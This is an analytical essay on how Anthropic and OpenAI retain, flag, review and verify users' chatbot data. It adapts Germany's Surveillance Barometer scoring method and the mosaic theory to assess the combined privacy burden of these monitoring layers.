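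If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the data much longer: up to two years for the text and up to seven for the classification scores, the ratings its safety systems gave the chat. Anthropic does not specify when either period begins. It also reserves the right to keep any chat as necessary to comply with the law, to resolve disputes, or "as necessary to combat violations" of the policy. The last ground is broad enough that Anthropic could keep the text for more than two years.

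The wording of Anthropic's privacy policy also affects what a flag can lead to. ConductAtlas, an archive that compares successive versions of companies' terms, shows two small changes in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. The earlier version described flagged content as potentially violating the usage policy, while the new one refers to content flagged as harmful or as potentially violating any of Anthropic's policies. Under both versions, Anthropic separates flagged text from the user's ID before training its safety systems on it, but may reconnect the two. Previously it could do so only to enforce the usage policy, but now it can also do so to enforce the terms of service.

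Neither change appears in the summary for users in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, so an assessor has to compare the full texts.

### Which users Anthropic asks for ID

The July policy also added a category called verification data. Depending on the verification method, this can include an image of a government ID and the details on it, a photo or video of the user's face, and a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can use to recognise the face. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the changes apply only to consumer accounts and were the policy's most substantive revision since September 2025. Persona had already been running checks since at least April.

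Anthropic has described the people it asks to complete the check in two different ways. After the new policy drew attention, employee Thariq Shihipar wrote on X that it applied only to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The Miami Herald reported that he presented the check as a way for them to appeal the flag.

The help page describes a wider group. According to Anthropic, a request may appear when someone uses certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. None of these requires a flag, so a security professional who applies for reduced blocking, for instance, may have to prove who she is without having done anything suspicious. The policy refers only to "certain circumstances", and CyberInsider pointed out that Anthropic does not specify them.

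The two descriptions are compatible if Shihipar was describing the practice in June and the help page describes everything Anthropic allows itself to do. The inventory should use the help page's broader description as the trigger, because the company could start checking more people without changing its documents. It should also include Shihipar's account, as an employee's statement about practice at the time.

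The check also may not always work as the appeal Shihipar described. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relayed complaints, collected by the news site Meduza, from Russian passport holders who lost their accounts after completing the check. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. The subscriber wrote that the account was suspended immediately after the passport upload, with "No explanation, no warning". Users in Georgia and Armenia reportedly described similar experiences.

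Nobody has shown that nationality was the reason. An earlier flag that the users never saw could have caused both the check and the suspension, which would fit Shihipar's account of who gets asked. But these users were suspended just after the check, so the inventory should list both suspension and restored access as things that can follow a check.

The earlier version of the help page makes this more plausible, because Anthropic listed under-18 use and sign-up from an unsupported location among the reasons an account might be banned after verification. An ID shows a person's age, and the country that issued it may hint at where they live. The latest version of the page replaces the list with a general reference to reasons such as repeated violations of the company's rules.

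Both versions also state that Anthropic uses verification data only to confirm who users are. But under the privacy policy, the company may also use this data to investigate abuse and security problems. When two documents conflict, the assessor should record both and ask the company which one governs.

Anthropic also does not explain what happens to a user who declines verification. The help page suggests better lighting or another document if a check fails, but it does not cover refusals. The policy says the user may "choose" to verify, and names consent as a possible legal basis for processing biometric data. How free that choice is depends on what the user loses by refusing.

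### The same questions at OpenAI

OpenAI stores ordinary chats in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company may keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". Someone who uses temporary chats for privacy can limit how long OpenAI keeps a conversation, but the conversation can still be monitored.

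The companies differ more in what they disclose about rule-breaking. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, allows the company to keep content or accounts it has banned for longer, but sets no limit. The sentence, which reads "may retain that data for to protect our services", seems to be missing words where a number might have been. Anthropic's two and seven years look long by comparison, but an assessor can record them, and a company should not score better because it published less.

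OpenAI gives more detail about human review. Its April statement on community safety says that reviewers assess flagged accounts with limited access to user information and under confidentiality rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), published six days later, says that the company's team "may review flagged content". Only the April wording suggests that a person looks at every flag. The May wording is probably more accurate for minor flags, because the usual response is an automated warning or block, which needs no reviewer.

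OpenAI also estimates the age of people on its consumer plans from their behavior. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which OpenAI published when it introduced the system in January, listed signals such as the account's age, usual hours of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. Both lists give only examples, so an outsider cannot tell whether the system changed or only its description did. The addition of topics matters for the inventory because a system can get them only from the conversations themselves, whereas it can take login times from a log.

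When age prediction is inconclusive, OpenAI applies its teenage settings, which restrict some sensitive content but leave the account working. An adult can remove them by giving Persona a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age and stops running age prediction on that account. It is not clear whether identifying herself once burdens the user's privacy less than continuing analysis of her behaviour.

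Anthropic allows only adults on its consumer service and disables accounts that appear to belong to a minor until the user proves her age through an outside firm, Yoti. She may not need an ID, because software can estimate her age from a selfie. Yoti deletes the images as soon as the check is done, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Anthropic therefore learns less from its age check than OpenAI does from its own, but an adult its systems mistake for a child loses access until she passes. Anthropic does not disclose which signals trigger the check.

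OpenAI also ties ID to particular capabilities, most clearly in cybersecurity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check for individuals who want to use restricted models. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey, which replaces a password and is held on a hardware device. Members who do not set one up can still use ChatGPT but return to standard access. The programme has since become Daybreak Access, with tiers called Blue and Red, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* tells individual members where to check their verification status. A request for a capability triggers the ID check, and applicants know in advance what they give up by refusing.

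In the table, "not stated" means that the companies' retention, moderation and verification pages discussed above give no answer.

| | Claude consumer plans | ChatGPT consumer plans |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | No fixed limit stated | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Text that broke the rules | Up to 2 years after a flag | May exceed 30 days; limit not stated (August 2026) |
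| Safety scores | Up to 7 years after a flag | Not stated |
| Human review | Staff investigate appeals; share of flags they read not stated | Trained staff assess flags (April 2026); share not stated |
| Trigger for age check | Signs of a minor; signals not stated | Behaviour and account history (since January 2026) |
| Images from age check | Yoti deletes them at once | Persona deletes them within 7 days |
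| Company learns from age check | Pass or fail | Date of birth or estimated age |
| ID check | Certain capabilities, integrity checks and other measures (reported April 2026; in the policy since 8 July 2026) | Restricted cybersecurity models (passkey also required since 1 September 2026) |
| Storage of ID | With Persona; period not stated | Not stated for cybersecurity access |

### One flagged message and one unflagged message

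The assessor should also trace a few examples, because a table cannot show how a message moves from one layer to another. Suppose the teacher uses Claude and has opted out of training. On 1 September 2026 she asks for a worksheet on acids in one chat and for the port-scanning script in another. She deletes both chats on 10 September.

A classifier reads the worksheet request and flags nothing. Anthropic deletes the text from its back-end storage by 10 October. It does not state whether it keeps a score for an unflagged chat, but it probably keeps nothing else from this one.

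The classifier flags the script as possible hacking. Each of the following steps could then happen, though none has to.

1. Anthropic rejects the request or gives her a lesser version of the service. She may or may not find out. In June 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported, the company said it would inform people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. It is unclear whether a home port scan would fall under that promise.
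2. The storage period grows. Anthropic can keep the text until about September 2028 and the score until about September 2033. Her decision to delete the chat presumably shortens neither period.
3. Her training choice stops protecting this chat. Under the policy, Anthropic uses conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection systems or to advance its safety research, even if the user has opted out. It detaches her user ID first but can restore the link to enforce its rules.
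4. An employee reads the conversation. A user in Georgia received a message, which nobody has authenticated, stating that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" on the account and that Anthropic's team had reviewed them. If it is genuine, flags can accumulate across an account before a person looks at them.
5. Anthropic asks for ID. Persona now holds her passport image and perhaps a selfie, and the flagged account has a verified name.
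6. Anthropic restores her access or bans her. If she appeals, its staff can open her verification records on Persona's platform, so contesting a mistaken flag may mean that more people see her passport.

In a serious case Anthropic may also disclose data to the authorities.

Counting from the day the teacher deleted the chats, Anthropic may keep the flagged text about 24 times as long as the worksheet, and the score about 85 times as long. This difference results from one automated judgment about a script she wanted for her own home network.

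OpenAI's path branches in a similar way. According to OpenAI, reviewers can dismiss a flag, rank it as low risk, send it for closer review or find a violation. A small subset of cases that suggest serious real-world harm goes to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI reports some of these cases to the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may message the parent when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Escalation can also start without a classifier, since OpenAI accepts reports from people who come across a shared chat.

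None of these documents gives the share of flagged messages that reach each step. The teacher's path would be rare if one flag in ten thousand led to an ID check, but an ordinary part of the service if one in twenty did. An outside assessor can map how data moves between the layers but has to ask the company how often it does.

The assessor should also ask what happens to a flag after review. A reviewer may conclude that the port scan was harmless, but neither company's retention page lists a shorter period for mistaken flags. The companies may still erase these records early. If they don't, an innocent user's record is kept as long as a guilty user's.

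### Mistakes that make a stack look lighter than it is

The most consequential mistake is to count the stored text but leave out the data derived from it. If Anthropic used its full retention periods, the teacher's words would be deleted after two years, but her score would remain for another five. During those five years, a record could show that her account once sent something resembling hacking, without the conversation that explained it. The score reveals less than the text but is harder to dispute. How much it adds to the privacy burden depends on whether it stays attached to her account, which Anthropic does not state. The company's summaries for account-level analysis are also derived data, and its consumer retention page lists no period for them.

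The inventory should also cover outside companies that receive user data. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, so someone who proves her identity on Claude and her age on ChatGPT may hand documents to the same firm under two different contracts. Anthropic's contracts limit its partners to verification and fraud prevention, and nothing suggests that Persona merges the two sets of records. The inventory should still list Persona and its access, along with the cloud and hosting companies that both providers name as recipients of personal data. Each entry should describe what the company can open, since one that stores encrypted files has very different access from one whose staff read chats.

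AI companies also receive data from outside sources. OpenAI receives information from "trusted security and safety partners" and may pass users' data to "industry peers" to prevent fraud and other illegal activity. Anthropic's January policy referred only to disclosing data to service providers. According to ConductAtlas, the July version covers both receiving and disclosing data, and adds abuse prevention as a purpose. An account could therefore come under suspicion because of something its owner did on another service. An inventory that traced only outgoing data would miss this trigger.

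Several records besides flagged chats can survive deletion, which assessors also tend to overlook. If a user rates a reply with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic may store the whole conversation for five years. If she allows training, de-identified chats can stay in its training systems for just as long, and deleting a chat does not remove it from models already trained on it. On ChatGPT, a file that she uploaded and saved separately stays in her library after she deletes the chat. OpenAI also keeps a record of her request to erase her data so that it can prove it complied.

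Most of these copies have nothing to do with misuse, so counting them all as monitoring would exaggerate the burden. The assessor should find out which copies the safety team can search. A rated conversation that only product researchers can open belongs in a general privacy review, but if investigators can open it when they examine an account, it is part of the monitoring stack.

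## Scoring how intrusive each layer is and how many people it reaches

An inventory of what each layer does doesn't show whether a passport check on a few hundred people is a heavier burden than a classifier that scans everyone's messages. The most developed method for such comparisons is the Surveillance Barometer, a scoring system for state surveillance. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg built it for the German justice and interior ministries, which published the results in May 2025.

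The researchers wanted a firmer measure than the terms used by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), which calls intrusions "minor", "weighty" or "particularly serious" without a fixed scale. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* (Kilchling and Ellebrecht, 2026) points out that the judges disagreed in the 2010 case on stored telephone data. The majority considered the storage an intrusion of the highest severity. One dissenting judge rated it slightly lower, and another thought it minor and not comparable to accessing what people had said.

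### The six steps

1. The researchers identify the areas of life in which the state can collect data about people. They settled on the home, communication, online activity, finances and movement in public.
2. They compile the legal provisions that let agencies collect data in those areas.
3. They score how intrusive each provision is on paper, with a deduction for safeguards.
4. They count how often agencies use it.
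5. They multiply intrusiveness by frequency to get a surveillance score.
6. They combine the scores into indices for a region, a type of agency or a technique such as phone tapping.

For the third step, the team takes 18 criteria from the BVerfG's case law, nine for how severe a power is and nine for how well the law protects the people affected. The team rates each criterion from 1 to 10 and weights it as follows.

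| Severity (S) | Weight | Safeguards (M) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| How private the information is | 10 | How serious the crime or danger must be | 10 |
| Possible effect on third parties | 4 | How strong the suspicion or threat must be | 10 |
| Use of data already in storage | 4 | Who must authorise the measure | 5 |
| Maximum duration | 3 | Other formal safeguards | 5 |
| Whether it reaches into the past or future | 3 | Protection of people who may refuse to testify | 3 |
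| Covertness | 3 | Duty to erase the data after use | 3 |
| Role of the person targeted | 2 | Duty to notify the people affected | 2 |
| Technique | 1 | Duty to keep records | 1 |
| Aim | 1 | External control | 1 |

Privacy has the largest weight in the severity score, at almost a third. Raising a power's privacy rating from 4 to 7 increases its severity by nearly one point, while the same rise in its technique rating adds only 0.1.

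The final intensity, NI, is the severity minus a deduction for safeguards:

NI = S − S × (0.15 × M / 10)

A power with a severity score of 6 and a safeguard score of 8 has its severity reduced by 12%, to 5.28. Even perfect safeguards would reduce it by only 15%. The researchers set this cap because a safeguard does not undo an intrusion. Without the cap, a covert search of someone's computer, which German law allows only under strict conditions, might score about the same as a routine request for a phone customer's details, which has few conditions.

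That is a good argument for having a cap, but not for 15% in particular. Suppose the computer search scores 8 for severity and 8 for safeguards, and the routine request scores 4 for severity and 1.5 for safeguards. The two would tie only if safeguards could remove up to about 69% of the severity, so a cap of 30% or 40% would also keep them well apart. Kilchling and Ellebrecht attribute the 15% figure to "intensive preliminary testing".

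A low cap helps anyone assessing a company because a provider that collects a lot of data will still score high, even if it supervises itself carefully. The main way to lower the score is to collect less.

The researchers score frequency by converting the number of uses per year into an index from 1 to 10. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point multiplies the number of uses instead of adding a fixed amount. On a simple scale of this kind, one use scores 1, ten uses score 2, a hundred score 3 and a million score 7. The researchers reason that it matters whether police carry out a highly intrusive measure 10 or 20 times, but not whether they make 100,001 or 100,500 routine requests. They also plan to calculate rates per 100,000 inhabitants to compare small states with large ones.

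The surveillance score is intensity times frequency and runs from 1 to 100. On the simple scale, a measure with an intensity of 7 and ten uses (a frequency rating of 2) would score 14, and one with an intensity of 4 and a million uses (a frequency rating of 7) would score 28.

### What the researchers found

Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) reports that the team assessed over 3,200 powers and found most of them moderately intrusive. Kilchling and Ellebrecht later reported about 3,500 provisions and sub-provisions. For the law as it stood in 2022, intensity scores ranged from 3.055 to 7.342 and averaged 5.312.

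Kilchling and Ellebrecht think the BVerfG contributes to this bunching because its rulings push different legislatures towards similar laws. But averaging nine ratings also pulls scores towards the middle. A power with the maximum rating of 10 for privacy and the minimum of 1 for everything else would have a severity of only 3.9, well below the mean of 5.756. The lack of extreme scores is therefore weak evidence that no power is extreme.

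The safeguards varied much more, from 1.343 to 8.143. Legislatures had given some powers strong protections and others of the same severity hardly any. Only the most severe powers had consistently strict protections. An assessor could look for similar inconsistencies in a monitoring stack. If two layers are about equally intrusive but the provider notifies users about only one, it needs a reason for the difference.

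The researchers also compared the federal government with the 16 states. On average, federal powers were moderately intrusive, scoring slightly below the overall mean, while Saarland's were the most intrusive and Saxony's the least. But when the researchers added up the scores, the federal level scored more than twice as high as the states, because it has specialised agencies and far more powers.

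For an AI provider, the average would be misleading. If the provider adds a mild layer to a set of intrusive ones, the average falls even though users are under more monitoring, while the sum at least rises.

### The missing numbers

These findings all concern what the law permits. The researchers could not calculate a full set of surveillance scores, because there are no reliable figures on how often agencies use their powers. According to heise online's *Monitoring*, the intelligence services refused to provide any figures, citing secrecy, and other authorities did not know theirs. Some staff still compile annual counts by leafing through paper files, and police forces have disabled automatic recording in some of their software, partly to prevent unlawful monitoring of employees' performance.

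This is a serious gap because the existence of a power is a poor guide to how often it is used. In a statement to a parliamentary committee, *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Fraktion der FDP*, Löffelmann (2021) notes that most of Germany's domestic intelligence laws allow agents to bug homes, but that agents have practically never done so. By contrast, investigators routinely search seized phones and computers under general powers that predate these devices, and this attracts little attention.

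The institute has since put its catalogue online. Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* describes a platform that will add intensity scores in a second phase and frequencies in a third, once the authorities keep better records. An AI company could start with frequencies, because its systems can log every classifier run and every request for ID. Figures that outsiders lack, such as the share of flagged messages that lead to human review, should therefore be easy to produce, though the company may not publish them.

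### How far to trust the scores

The weights are judgements, and small changes to the numbers can reverse the result, as with Alexy's formula. Suppose one measure collects very private information, so it scores 8 for privacy and 4 on everything else, while another scores 4 for privacy and 6 on everything else. With the Barometer's weights, the second measure is more severe, at 5.35 against 5.29. If privacy had a weight of 12 instead of 10, which the BVerfG's rulings would also allow, the first would be more severe, at 5.45 against 5.27.

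The scores are still useful because they let two people who disagree about whether a measure is "serious" find out which rating or weight they disagree about. An assessor should repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of weights and rely only on rankings that stay the same under all of them. A ranking is usually enough to decide which layer to examine first, so the scores don't need to be precise to two decimal places.

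Adding up the scores causes a different problem, because it works only if measures do not affect one another. Löffelmann thinks they probably do, and expects a bundle to weigh less than the sum of its parts. That seems right when two measures collect much the same information, as when police film a front door and also track the resident's phone. But a bundle can also weigh more, as when a passport is attached to a stored conversation, so an assessor has to examine the combinations themselves.

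A sum also depends on how finely someone divides the measures. The online catalogue, which reflects the law at the end of 2025, lists 5,256 powers, about 1,750 more than Kilchling and Ellebrecht counted for 2024. German parliaments can hardly have created that many in a year, so most of the increase probably comes from how the researchers count and what they include. As Linzbach pointed out about statutes, a longer list need not mean less freedom. Similarly, a provider that runs six small fraud classifiers would look worse than one with a single large classifier for the same purpose, so the assessor should count layers by what they collect, not by how engineers package them.

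Because the frequency index is logarithmic, it understates increases in mass monitoring. On the simple scale above, a measure with an intensity of 4 gains four points when it expands from 10 million uses to 100 million, the same as when it expands from one use to ten. A provider could therefore extend a classifier to 90 million more conversations with little effect on the classifier's score.

Frequency still tends to dominate the final result. The most intrusive power in the German data has an intensity only 2.4 times that of the least intrusive one, while the frequency index can differ by a factor of ten. On the same simple scale, the mildest power would outscore the most intrusive one if police used the mild power a million times and the intrusive one ten times. Some people would accept that ranking and others would not, but anyone who multiplies the scores gets a ranking without having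 to defend it. That is another reason to report intensity and reach side by side.

A score for reach also needs a clear unit. The German study treated passenger data as the most frequent intrusion because airlines sent federal police more than 424 million pieces of data in 2022, although targeted searches of those data were much rarer. Federal police also reported 86,428 queries about who was using an internet address, and the researchers assumed that each hit concerned one connection. heise online objected that many customers can share one address, so a query may affect people nobody was looking for.

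Counting chatbot accounts or messages can misstate how many people monitoring reaches. A family may share one login, and one busy user may send more messages than a hundred others. An assessor should count people where possible, or accounts if not, and record separately how many had their messages scanned, flagged, read by staff or linked to an ID.

Even good totals cannot show the burden on individuals or specific groups, a limit that Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer (2022) acknowledged in *Überwachungsbarometer für Deutschland*, an early outline of the method. National statistics would not have shown the burden on Uzun, the bomber who objected to the combined measures against him. Similarly, a figure for all users would not show whether a provider's ID checks fell mainly on security researchers or on people from a few countries.

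### Measuring the freedom that remains

Pohle, who studies privacy and surveillance at an internet research institute in Berlin, doubts that anyone can sensibly total up surveillance, partly because the scale has no fixed maximum. As more of life produces data, more surveillance becomes possible, so existing surveillance looks smaller by comparison. He also expects legislatures to understate the total, because they will usually calculate it when they want a new power. A provider that scores its own stack before launching a new layer has the same incentive to understate.

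Pohle proposes starting instead with the freedoms the constitution guarantees and subtracting surveillance from them. The legislature would have to show which freedoms people can still exercise without surveillance or the expectation of it. This shifts the burden of justification, since a critic needs only one counterexample to refute a claim that some part of life is free of surveillance.

Unlike the Barometer, the approach also sets a limit. Pohle thinks surveillance has gone too far when the only spaces free from surveillance that the legislature can still name have no place in ordinary life. His examples are freedom from location tracking for people in a mobile dead zone, and private messages for people who compile their own messaging software.

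Under this test, a chatbot provider would have to name things the chemistry teacher can do without leaving a record its staff could open. Being able to ask about her antidepressant in an ordinary chat without such a record would be a real freedom. If she had to set up a business account with zero data retention first, the provider would be offering her something close to the dead zone.

Pohle's method works better as a check on the scores than as a way to decide which layer to remove, because it does not compare layers. Five layers with moderate scores could still leave a user unable to do anything without being recorded, and no individual score would show this.

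### Counting the benefits

The Barometer measures only the burden of surveillance, so two powers can have the same score even if one has helped to stop bombings and the other has achieved nothing. Löffelmann, who teaches at a federal college for public administration, told the parliamentary committee that the exercise is ultimately about weighing intrusions against the security they are meant to provide. In the preface to *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung und Verhältnismäßigkeitsgrundsatz* (2022), he hopes that a working calculation would get legislators to think about burdens and benefits again, instead of reacting to each new threat or court ruling.

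Nobody can judge proportionality from the privacy burden alone. But the burden is still worth calculating separately first, because people who disagree about how much misuse a classifier prevents may still agree on how intrusive it is. A single net figure would mix the two questions.

The Barometer partly mixes burden with benefit. A quarter of its safeguards score depends on how serious a crime or danger must be before a power can be used, so a phone tap reserved for terrorism scores lower than the same tap for theft. If an assessor then weighs that score against the benefit of preventing terrorism, the seriousness of terrorism counts twice. The 15% cap limits the error to about 3% of the score, but a review of an AI provider can avoid it altogether by counting the aim only as part of the benefit.

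Löffelmann would also like to set an overall ceiling, to counteract the habit of adding powers and never removing any. Legislators who wanted new powers would have to look for old ones to repeal. But the ceiling would need a number, and Poscher and his colleagues share the widespread doubt that anyone can derive an absolute limit. A provider could get much of the same effect by requiring anyone who proposes a new layer to name an existing one to remove or reduce, or to explain why that isn't possible.

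### Adapting the factors to an AI service

Löffelmann doubted that a national calculation could include private companies, partly because the effects of their data processing are hard to separate from those of the state's. A review of one provider is much narrower, and most of the severity factors apply to it with some changes.

How private the information is should still carry the most weight, but this is harder to rate for a chatbot conversation, which contains whatever the user typed, than for a request to a bank, which produces bank records. The assessor could rate both a typical conversation and a sensitive one. Effects on third parties also matter. The teacher's complaint names her landlord, and a recruiter may paste in the résumés of people who have never used the service.

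Maximum duration is a workable criterion for rating a phone tap, which ends on a set date, but many AI layers run indefinitely and would all get the top rating. Rating them by how many months of activity they combine makes more sense. The covertness criterion needs adjusting too. Providers announce in general terms that they monitor, but a user may never learn that staff have read a particular chat, so the rating should depend on whether she finds out that they read it.

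Among the safeguards, the required level of suspicion translates easily into the trigger that the inventory records for each layer. The list of serious crimes becomes a list of the harms for which the provider may use a layer. A short, specific list protects users better than allowing the provider to use the layer for any violation of its policies.

Company monitoring has no real equivalent to authorisation by a judge. A company could require a manager outside the safety team to approve opening a stored conversation, which would prevent some casual snooping. But the manager and the investigator have the same employer, whereas a judge's approval is valuable because the judge does not work for the police. Internal approval should therefore get a low rating, and only approval by someone the company cannot overrule should get a higher one. Löffelmann's book instead treats the lack of a court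 order as a burden in its own right. That would help in comparing a company's monitoring with the state's, but not in ranking the layers, because nearly all of them would get the same penalty.

It is also hard for a provider to copy the protection for people with a legal right to refuse to testify, such as doctors and lawyers, because it seldom knows a user's profession and would have to collect more data to verify it. It could instead restrict access to conversations about health or legal problems, but its software would have to analyse a conversation to recognise the topic.

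The erasure factor should move from safeguards to severity. In the Barometer, raising the erasure rating from worst to best lowers a power's intensity by only about 1%. That is far too little for a service where storage periods differ widely and every later search or disclosure depends on the stored copy.

The score also needs some new factors. Löffelmann counts the volume of data as part of the burden of surveillance, and it should have its own rating here because a chat history can run to thousands of pages. Another rating should cover who reads the text, since many people would mind an employee reading about their illness more than a program scanning for malware. The Barometer covers such differences only under technique, if at all, and technique has about 3% of the severity weight.

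The Barometer also has no factor for mistakes, because it rates powers as the law describes them, not individual operations. For an AI layer, the assessor needs the false flag rate, which is the share of innocent users or messages that the layer marks as misuse. If a classifier scans 10 million innocent messages a day and flags 0.1% of them, it produces 10,000 daily false alarms. The assessor should score the layer once for people it never flags and once for people it flags by mistake. It may be a slight intrusion for nearly everyone and a serious one for the teacher, whose port-scanning script the provider could keep for years.

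## What the layers reveal in combination

Scores for individual layers leave out what the records reveal when combined. A passport scan and a year of chats under a nickname might each get a moderate score for intrusiveness, but together they show what a named person worried about during that year.

### Joining chats to a legal identity

Linking two sets of records usually requires only an account number that appears in both. How much the link adds depends on what the provider already knows. The chemistry teacher pays for her subscription, so her billing record probably contains her name. A passport would confirm her name and add her date of birth and a photograph. For someone who opened a free account with a throwaway email address, a passport would put a name on a log that had been anonymous.

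If that free user shows a passport in December, it also links her name to everything still in the account, including messages she wrote in January because she thought nobody could identify her. Deleting the passport image a week later doesn't undo this if the provider keeps her name or the verification firm keeps a reference number that leads back to it. An assessor should therefore ask who could join the records, as well as whether anyone has.

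Some chats identify their author without any ID check. The teacher's complaint to her landlord contains her name and address, so detaching her user ID from the chat would not hide who wrote it. Anthropic detaches user IDs from flagged chats before it trains safety systems on them.

### Inferring what no message states

Suppose the teacher asks about an antidepressant in March. In April she stops asking for worksheets. In May she asks when an employer can demand a doctor's note, and in June she asks for help with a household budget on half pay. She never says she is off work with depression, but anyone who reads the four months together will probably conclude that she is.

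They could be wrong. She may have asked about the drug for her brother, and the worksheets may have stopped because her pupils were sitting exams. A mistaken inference like this is hard to contest because it doesn't rest on any single message she could explain.

Account-level analysis depends on the same kind of inference. A method that finds a fraud ring in hundreds of innocent-looking messages could also find an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave a job. The companies describe using it only against misuse, and nothing suggests otherwise, but that restriction comes from their policies, and the data would allow other uses.

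Storage also lets the privacy burden grow after a chat ends. A provider that still has a chat from 2026 can run a 2028 model over it and draw conclusions that no tool could have drawn when the user wrote it. Assessors can only guess what future tools might infer from stored chats, but if they rate the chats by today's tools, they are still guessing and will usually underestimate the burden.

### The copyright case that froze deleted chats

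Records a company keeps for its own reasons can become useful to somebody else. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's work. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement by users.

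Hardly any of the people affected by the order were involved in the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models without a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI had to keep these customers' deleted chats indefinitely, and presumably their temporary chats too.

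OpenAI called the demand an overreach and asked the judge to reconsider. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explains that the court refused because it was too early to weigh proportionality. The court reasoned that even short-lived data can matter once a lawsuit has begun, so OpenAI had to keep storing the chats until more facts were available. That is sensible from a judge's point of view, since erased evidence can't be restored, but it meant that users' chats were stored before the court had weighed whether storing them was proportionate.

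The parties settled the point between themselves, so it was never really tested. On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to store new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI kept the data it already held from April to September 2025, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* adds that the company had to keep logs from accounts that the Times had flagged. The April start date probably reflects OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion period, since a chat deleted in late April would still have been on the servers when the order arrived in May.

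In an update that October, OpenAI wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and that it would not hand the data to the Times or the court "at this time". So the order shows that data can be reused on a huge scale, but it is weak evidence of how much harm that reuse does. OpenAI was also the defendant and had a strong incentive to make the demand look bad.

ChatGPT Enterprise customers were exempt from the order because the judge clarified in late May that it did not cover them. A different judge could have ruled otherwise. Zero data retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their text, so there was nothing to preserve, whichever judge heard the case.

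An assessor can account for this by estimating how much data each store would expose if a legal demand arrived tomorrow. A store that holds chats for 30 days would expose a month of them, plus whatever accumulates if a court then stops the deletion. Flagged text that Anthropic keeps for up to two years is exposed for much longer, though it comes from far fewer people. The chance of such a demand is unknown, and one case is not enough to estimate it.

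### The mosaic theory

American courts have argued since 2010 about whether collecting many individually harmless pieces of information can invade a person's privacy. The legal question is when such collection counts as a search, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and police usually need a warrant to search.

Police in Washington suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine, so they put a GPS device on his Jeep and tracked it for four weeks without a valid warrant. Although any passer-by could have seen each trip, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a case named after Jones's co-defendant, that the tracking was a search, because a month of trips reveals habits that no single trip does. In the judges' example, a visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby shop some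 weeks later changes what it means. The judges also pointed out that prolonged tracking shows what a person doesn't do, much as the missing worksheets do in the teacher's case.

Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The name came from the US government, which had long argued in national security cases that it should be allowed to withhold harmless-looking documents because an enemy could piece them together.

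The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but did so because the police had physically trespassed on the car. Five of the nine justices also accepted, in two opinions, that long-term tracking invades a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority applied that idea to phone company records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether obtaining a shorter period would be.

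### Kerr's objection and the replies

Orin Kerr, a law professor, made the best-known case against the mosaic theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts normally take an investigation step by step and ask whether each step was a search. Under the mosaic theory, steps that are not searches individually together become a search at some point, and Kerr argued that nobody can say whether that takes two days of tracking or twenty. It is also unclear whether a week of GPS data and a week of observation by officers belong to the same mosaic, or what happens if two agencies collect half each. Police need to know before they start, but a judge can decide only afterwards. Kerr concluded that courts should reject the theory.

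Justice Samuel Alito gave one reply in *Jones*. He declined to say exactly when the tracking had become a search, because four weeks was surely too long, and pointed out that police who are unsure can always get a warrant. This protects people in clear cases and puts the burden of doubt on the police, but it leaves the line undefined. Another law professor, Christopher Slobogin, answered that legislatures could draw the line, and drafted a model statute to show how.

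Slobogin's answer suits a company better than a court. Judges have to derive a threshold from the constitution, and no principle justifies choosing nine days over ten. A provider can choose a threshold and publish it, for instance by requiring a manager's approval before anyone opens more than 30 days of one user's chats. Thirty days would be arbitrary, but staff and users would know the rule in advance.

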